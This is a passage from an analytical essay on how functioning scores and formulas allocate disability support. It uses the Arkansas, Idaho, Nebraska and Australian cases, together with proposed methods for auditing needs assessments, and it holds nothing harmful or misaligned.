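For the hiring platform, the people who face the barriers should have the largest say in the weights, because they know how much each barrier affects them. But some questions should not depend on weights. If applicants must complete the test to be considered for the job, the auditor should first require that disabled applicants be able to complete it, and use people's preferences only to rank other improvements.

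### When a threshold is too high for some and too low for others

Anyone who sets a minimum for everybody faces a dilemma. If the minimum is high enough for a decent life, some people with severe impairments may be unable to reach it whatever others do, but if it is low enough for everyone to reach, people can meet it and still live miserably. On the platform, requiring every applicant to be able to complete the test unaided might be asking the impossible of someone with a severe intellectual disability, while requiring only that everyone be able to open the first page would help almost nobody.

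Describing capabilities broadly makes the dilemma less common, because a person who can't take the test may still be able to show an employer her skills in another way. That alternative has to be as good an opportunity as the test.

If some people still can't reach the minimum, the auditor can keep the requirement anyway, following Begon's view. But a regulator can't fine a company for failing to do the impossible, and if every platform fails the same requirement, the result doesn't help an employer choose between them. The auditor could publish two figures for each capability, the level applicants are owed and the best level current technology allows. The company would be responsible for falling short of the lower figure, and the gap between the two would show where research is needed.

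Thresholds can also direct help to the wrong people. Suppose a company wants as many applicants as possible to be able to read at least 80% of the test questions with their own equipment. One applicant can read 70% and another can read 10%. Helping the first will probably be cheaper, and the company may never help the second.

Alkire and colleagues describe versions of their measure that account for how far below the line a person is. The first applicant's gap is (80 − 70) / 80 = 0.125, and the second's is (80 − 10) / 80 = 0.875, seven times as large. Squaring the gaps makes the second count 49 times as much as the first. A company that used the squared version as its target would have a strong reason to help the people furthest behind. But it would need data in which the distances between scores are meaningful, such as percentages, and not just answers of "easily" or "with difficulty".

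### Can a partial ranking be public?

Dominance and separate thresholds don't supply the complete ranking that resourcists demand of a public standard.

The practical case for this demand is strong. Suppose a city must buy one of two hiring platforms. Blind people can't use the first, and the second gives nobody a way to contest a mistaken rejection. A partial ranking doesn't settle the choice, so an official will weigh the two faults privately. Applicants won't know what weights she used, and she may not know either. Publishing four scores also lets a company advertise only its best one. Measuring income instead would at least give everybody the same answer.

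But a complete ranking may be no easier to understand or check. Anyone can understand that 90 of 100 screen reader users couldn't submit the test, and a journalist with a screen reader and some volunteers could check it. Few people could explain a score of 0.675 or guess from it that most of those users couldn't submit the test. Someone who hears only that blind applicants score higher than sighted ones would be misled about the platform.

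Resourcists also get a simple ranking only by leaving some resources out. Once Pogge adds clean air to income, somebody has to decide how much clean air makes up for a lower wage. A longer list of resources needs weights as much as a list of capabilities does.

A partial ranking is therefore public enough for finding barriers and deciding which to fix first, provided the auditor publishes the thresholds before she collects the scores. It isn't enough for choosing between two flawed platforms or dividing a fixed budget. In those cases, the resourcists are right that people are owed a rule they can inspect, so the city should publish its weights before it sees the bids.

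## What happens when functioning scores decide who gets support

Several governments use functioning scores to decide how much care disabled people get. An assessor asks what a person needs help with, software combines the answers into a score, and the score sets her weekly hours of care or her yearly budget. Most of these scoring formulas are simpler than the hiring platform's model because people wrote the rules in advance, so it is easier to find which step went wrong.

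### How Arkansas allotted home care

Arkansas uses Medicaid money to pay carers who help disabled people wash, dress, eat and move about at home. For about seventeen years, nurses from the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. In January 2016, DHS began using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to decide instead. The state Supreme Court's ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017) describes how it worked. A nurse recorded answers to 286 questions, and the formula used them to put the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier.

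Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who represented beneficiaries in suits against the state, explains the scoring. For tasks such as turning over in bed or using the toilet, the nurse generally chose a number from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence), with 3 for "limited assistance" and 4 for "extensive assistance". The nurse also recorded diagnoses, treatments, equipment such as ventilators, and symptoms such as fever and weight loss.

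Only about 60 of the items affected the tier. The formula worked through them like a flowchart, so a single answer could send a person down a different branch. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one item meant losing dozens of hours of care a month.

The formula came from interRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers, but DHS chose the number of hours for each tier. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set those numbers.

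### Seven people's hours

Seven people sued in 2017. The court's opinion lists their weekly hours before and after the change:

| Plaintiff | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Peggy Sanders | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Marcus Strope | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Winnie Winston | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | 42 | 33 | 21% |

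Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and Wolf is quadriplegic. Such conditions seldom improve much in a year, so a fall in need is unlikely to explain their cuts. Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and had been left in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated. She had no family or friends nearby and couldn't afford more help.

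People who sue are not typical of everyone affected. The plaintiffs themselves told the court that RUGs had reduced hours for 47% of beneficiaries and raised them for 43%. Legal Aid of Arkansas complained that DHS had not published how large the changes were or who had gained and lost hours. Publishing only the average change would not have shown this. If every change had been ten hours a week, the average would have been a loss of less than half an hour, which would have hidden what happened to Jones.

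Legal Aid of Arkansas suspected that people with the most severe limitations had lost the most. Of the roughly 100 people who had sought its help, most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. People who lost many hours had more reason to look for a lawyer, so the pattern may be exaggerated. However, nobody had qualified by September 2016 for the top tier, which offered 81 hours, compared with an earlier limit of 56.

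Some of the plaintiffs considered moving into nursing homes. DHS estimated that institutional care cost about $50,100 per person a year on average, compared with $18,170 for the home-care programme. A cut that forced someone into an institution could therefore cost the state money.

### Errors in the software and the items

Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman who needed almost constant care, brought an earlier case in federal court. RUGs had cut her eligibility from 46 hours a week to 35, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. At the trial in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, who had developed the formula, to work out her tier from her assessment. Fries's answer was different from the one the state's software had given. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation and promised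 to restore her hours.

The company that supplied the software had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries. He didn't consider the omission an error, since New York used the same version, but he judged the other version a slightly better match for Arkansas. The company also miscoded cerebral palsy, and accepted responsibility for that mistake, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom were allotted too few hours.

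All these people would have lost care even if a nurse had scored them perfectly. Nobody at DHS was likely to notice, because the official in charge of the programme and his senior staff testified that they couldn't explain the formula and knew of no colleague who could.

Other problems came from the questions. De Liban found that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. The item on eating covers getting food into the mouth but not cooking it, and Jones's account shows that a person may be able to use a fork and still go hungry. A good score for eating is therefore poor evidence that someone can get a meal, unless another part of the formula gives enough weight to cooking.

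De Liban also claimed that catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours by moving her to another branch of the flowchart. Fries denied this.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

Jacobs won only part of her case. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, Marshall (2016) found for her on the claim that DHS hadn't given proper notice of its decision, but for DHS on the claim that the programme lacked "ascertainable standards". He had earlier refused to ban the assessment tool itself (Justia, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016).

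The seven plaintiffs in the state case also challenged the notice DHS had given. In December 2015, DHS had told beneficiaries in writing that they would "continue to receive the same services", and its public notice of the new rule didn't mention RUGs. Kemp's court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven because DHS had probably broken the law on giving notice of new rules and the plaintiffs had suffered harm that money couldn't repair. According to Arkansas DHS, the trial court barred it in May 2018 from using RUGs for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

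DHS issued an emergency rule and kept using the formula. The trial judge held DHS in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned his decision 5-2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By April 2019, DHS had adopted a new rule and the trial court had lifted its ban (*Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Arkansas Supreme Court, 2019). The courts did not hold in any of these rulings that RUGs measured people's needs badly, and a state could meet their main objection by announcing the same formula clearly.

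### A better measure with a cap

Arkansas replaced RUGs with a method that adds up the minutes of help a person needs for tasks such as dressing, eating and bathing (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). This method is easier to check than a flowchart. If the assessor allows ten minutes for a bath that takes forty, the person can dispute that figure.

But the state also limited what it would spend on each person. Under the plan the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described, someone who needed help with two of three activities (moving about, eating and using the toilet) could get up to $20,000 of care a year, and people with less extensive needs up to $5,000. Suppose an assessor correctly finds that a woman in the first group needs 35 hours a week. At $18 an hour, the rate Arkansas set for personal care in 2016, her care would cost

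35 × 52 × $18 = $32,760

The cap covers about 21 hours a week. No improvement in the assessment would get her the other 14 hours, though people could ask for a temporary increase in exceptional circumstances, such as the death of a carer.

*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that the new system also found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their services before they could appeal. In 2023 DHS agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over such cuts. It also agreed to continue services by default while a person pursued a timely appeal, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000* (2023).

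### Idaho's secret formula

*Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016), by the federal judge Lynn Winmill, explains that Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for community care if they give up their entitlement to institutional care. A program called the Budget Tool calculates the amount from an assessment. In July 2011 the state changed the tool's variables, weights and constant, and many budgets fell, by up to 42%. The notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower (Midpage, 2015).

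A formula with these parts usually has the form

budget = constant + (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

If an official lowers the constant by $3,000, everyone's budget falls by the same amount, even though nobody's needs have changed. A participant who compared this year's assessment with last year's would not find the reason for the cut. She would need the formula, which Idaho refused to disclose, claiming it was a trade secret.

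The lawsuit revealed that the state's records were flawed and that it had discarded most of them before building the tool from the rest. In March 2016, Winmill held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. He gave the state 90 days to propose reforms, including a plan to repair the tool. His ruling went further than the Arkansas rulings because it required the state to correct the calculation as well as the notices.

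Under the settlement that followed, participants can copy the booklet in which the assessor records their scores. The state also agreed to write down what a person must show to get a larger budget (National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*). Implementation has been slow. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an independent official, to speed it up (ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*).

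### Nebraska adopts interRAI

Nebraska began using interRAI assessments for people with developmental disabilities in July 2025. By September 2026, nearly 900 people had lost funding (KFF Health News, *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities*, 2026). One man had spent twenty years in the "high" tier, which paid for one-to-one care at his day programme. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes him sitting on the sidelines while others bowled.

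The same article reports that 717 more people gained access to services after the change, during a wider effort to clear a decades-old waiting list. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the new scores are accurate, because a state can serve more people by giving some of them less.

Nicholas Bessey, a Nebraskan with a disability, is suing the state over its assessment process, with support from four non-profit organisations (National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*). He alleges that his notice did not state his previous funding level or the dollar amount of his budget. If so, Nebraska has repeated the fault for which Arkansas and Idaho lost their cases. Two mental health professionals whose children are assessed under the system have published a list of seven errors in it (Bamer's *Mental health professionals highlight errors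 in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled* (2026)). On 31 August 2026 the state announced that it would seek an independent evaluation (Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026)).

### Australia's move to standard assessments

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme gives disabled people individual budgets for support. Planners have traditionally decided what is "reasonable and necessary" after reading reports from each person's own doctors and therapists. In 2020 the agency that runs the scheme proposed "independent assessments" instead, in which contracted professionals would score people using standard questionnaires, including the WHO's WHODAS 2.0.

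Disability organisations objected that a stranger couldn't understand a person's life in a few hours, and that budgets would follow mechanically from the scores. Bruce Bonyhady, one of the scheme's founders, called the proposal "robo-planning". The agency answered that the existing system favoured people who could afford good reports, and that people with similar needs got different budgets depending on where they lived. Australia's disability ministers abandoned the proposal in July 2021.

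A law passed in 2024 revived the idea. It bases budgets on an assessment of support needs and lets the government set out in separate rules how they are calculated. In September 2025 the agency chose a tool called I-CAN, in which a trained assessor talks to the person and rates how often she needs support and how much. The agency planned to start using it in mid-2026 with people aged 16 and over.

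I-CAN is a better starting point than a list of diagnoses because it assesses support needs directly. But someone must still decide how many dollars each rating is worth, and Arkansas and Idaho both went wrong at that step. Advocates also object that, under the planned system, an appeal tribunal could order a new assessment but couldn't correct the budget. The agency stresses that the assessments are free, so people will no longer have to pay for specialist reports.

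### The case for standard scores

The agency's complaint about unequal reports is the best argument for standard assessments. When officials rely on judgement, a person with an articulate relative or a sympathetic nurse may get more care than someone with the same needs who has neither. Arkansas similarly argued that nurses' discretion had invited favouritism, but beneficiaries replied that the state had no evidence. Nebraska DHHS's *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) also appeals to consistency.

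The federal government took the same side while the Arkansas case was in the state courts. A federal Medicaid official refused to let DHS go back to nurses' judgement, writing that her agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette).

Some evidence suggests that trained assessors agree with one another. In 2008 John Hirdes and colleagues published a trial of interRAI assessments in twelve countries. Two assessors scored each of 783 people within 72 hours, without knowing each other's results. Across the 161 items shared by several versions of the assessment, agreement averaged 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement for questions about people's daily lives, and no one has shown agreement as high among the nurses in Arkansas when they used their discretion.

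Agreement on items doesn't guarantee agreement on hours, however. Suppose a person's tier depends on five items, and two assessors agree on each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. They will agree on all five in only

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59% of cases. Many of the disagreements won't change her tier, but if she is near a boundary, one of them could cost her several hours a week. Consistent scores can also be consistently wrong. Every nurse in Arkansas could have scored eating in the same way without recording that Jones couldn't cook.

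Fries had advised that people already on a programme should keep their hours or lose them gradually, and that staff should have some room to adjust the formula's results. Arkansas didn't follow this advice. Letting staff make limited adjustments keeps most of the consistency, provided they record their reasons and someone checks whether the adjustments favour particular groups.

### Which faults belong to the data

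Some of the failures would have happened however well officials did their jobs, because the scores lacked the necessary information, and others would have happened even if the scores had been perfect.

| Fault | Example | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| An item misses the need | Eating doesn't include cooking | Functioning data |
| The score describes one day | A yearly visit to someone whose condition fluctuates | Functioning data |
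| The score omits surroundings or unpaid help | Two people get the same score, but only one has family nearby | Functioning data |
| The software contains errors | Diabetes and cerebral palsy in Arkansas | Administration |
| People can't see or understand the rules | Idaho's formula | Administration |
| Nobody can justify the link from scores to care | Arkansas's lost data, Idaho's discarded records | Administration |
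| A cap limits care after the assessment | Arkansas's spending limits | Administration |

Administrative faults caused most of the documented harm, and officials could have prevented them. Faults in the data are harder to prove, and the courts offered little help with them. For instance, nobody showed how many people in Arkansas scored too well because the nurse came on a good day, but the effect could be large. A person with multiple sclerosis might need 40 hours of help a week for two weeks out of three and 60 hours in the third, during a relapse. If the nurse visits in a good week and the state grants 40 hours, that person will be 20 hours short in every bad week.

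Leaving out unpaid help repeats the fault of ignoring conversion. Thirty hours of paid care may be plenty for a man whose wife cooks and gets him up at night, but dangerously little for a man who lives alone. Yet counting the wife's help could lead the state to take it for granted and cut her husband's hours. An assessor should therefore record how much help relatives give and, separately, whether they are able and willing to continue.

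### Checking a needs assessment

An auditor of such a system should begin by having a second assessor, who has not seen the earlier scores, visit a random sample of people within a few days of the first assessment. The auditor should compare both the answers and the resulting hours of support. If 10 of 50 people end up in a different tier, the estimated rate of tier changes is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. For people whose conditions fluctuate, the auditor should add a third visit some months later or ask them to keep a diary.

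She should also recalculate the results with a separate program written from the published rules. In Jacobs's case, Fries found the discrepancy by working through a single assessment. Changing one answer at a time would test De Liban's claim about pneumonia, since a new illness should rarely reduce a person's care.

To compare scores with observed need, the auditor has to know what help people require, which isn't the same as what they get. Suppose a woman receives 30 paid hours a week, her daughter provides another 12, and 6 hours' worth of washing, exercises and meals don't happen. Her need is

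30 + 12 + 6 = 48 hours

If the state paid for 30 hours of care, a formula that predicted 30 hours would look perfectly accurate to an auditor who used paid care as the label. Legal Aid of Arkansas advised its clients to log the care their relatives provided and the care they needed but didn't get, and an auditor could ask a sample of people in every tier to do the same. She should then publish the hours people need beside the hours the state pays for, so that readers don't mistake a shortage of money for low need.

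Finally, the auditor should test whether appeals correct mistakes. Of 196 people who had appealed in Arkansas, De Liban counted nine who won, mostly on procedural grounds. If the diabetes omission harmed the same share of appellants as of other beneficiaries, it harmed about 37 of them, so the hearings missed most of these cases. In Nebraska, none of the 230 appeals filed by May 2026 had succeeded, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Developmental disability advocates seek fresh takes on policy* (2026). Some may still have been awaiting a decision. But if all had been decided and just 2% of the scores were wrong, hearings that reliably caught errors would have had only about a 1% chance of producing no successes.

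Hearing officers may not be able to judge a formula. In Idaho, they considered it beyond their authority and expertise to question the result, according to Richard Eppink of the ACLU. Appealing can also be risky. In Arkansas, a person who wanted to keep her hours until the hearing had to appeal within ten days, and she would owe the state for the extra care if she lost.

An appeal works as a check on scoring only if the person gets her answers, last year's answers and the rule that connects them to her hours, in a format she can use. Her care has to continue while she waits, and the hearing officer must have the power to change the hours. For the mistakes found by recalculating, the auditor can count how many of the people affected appealed and how many got their hours back.
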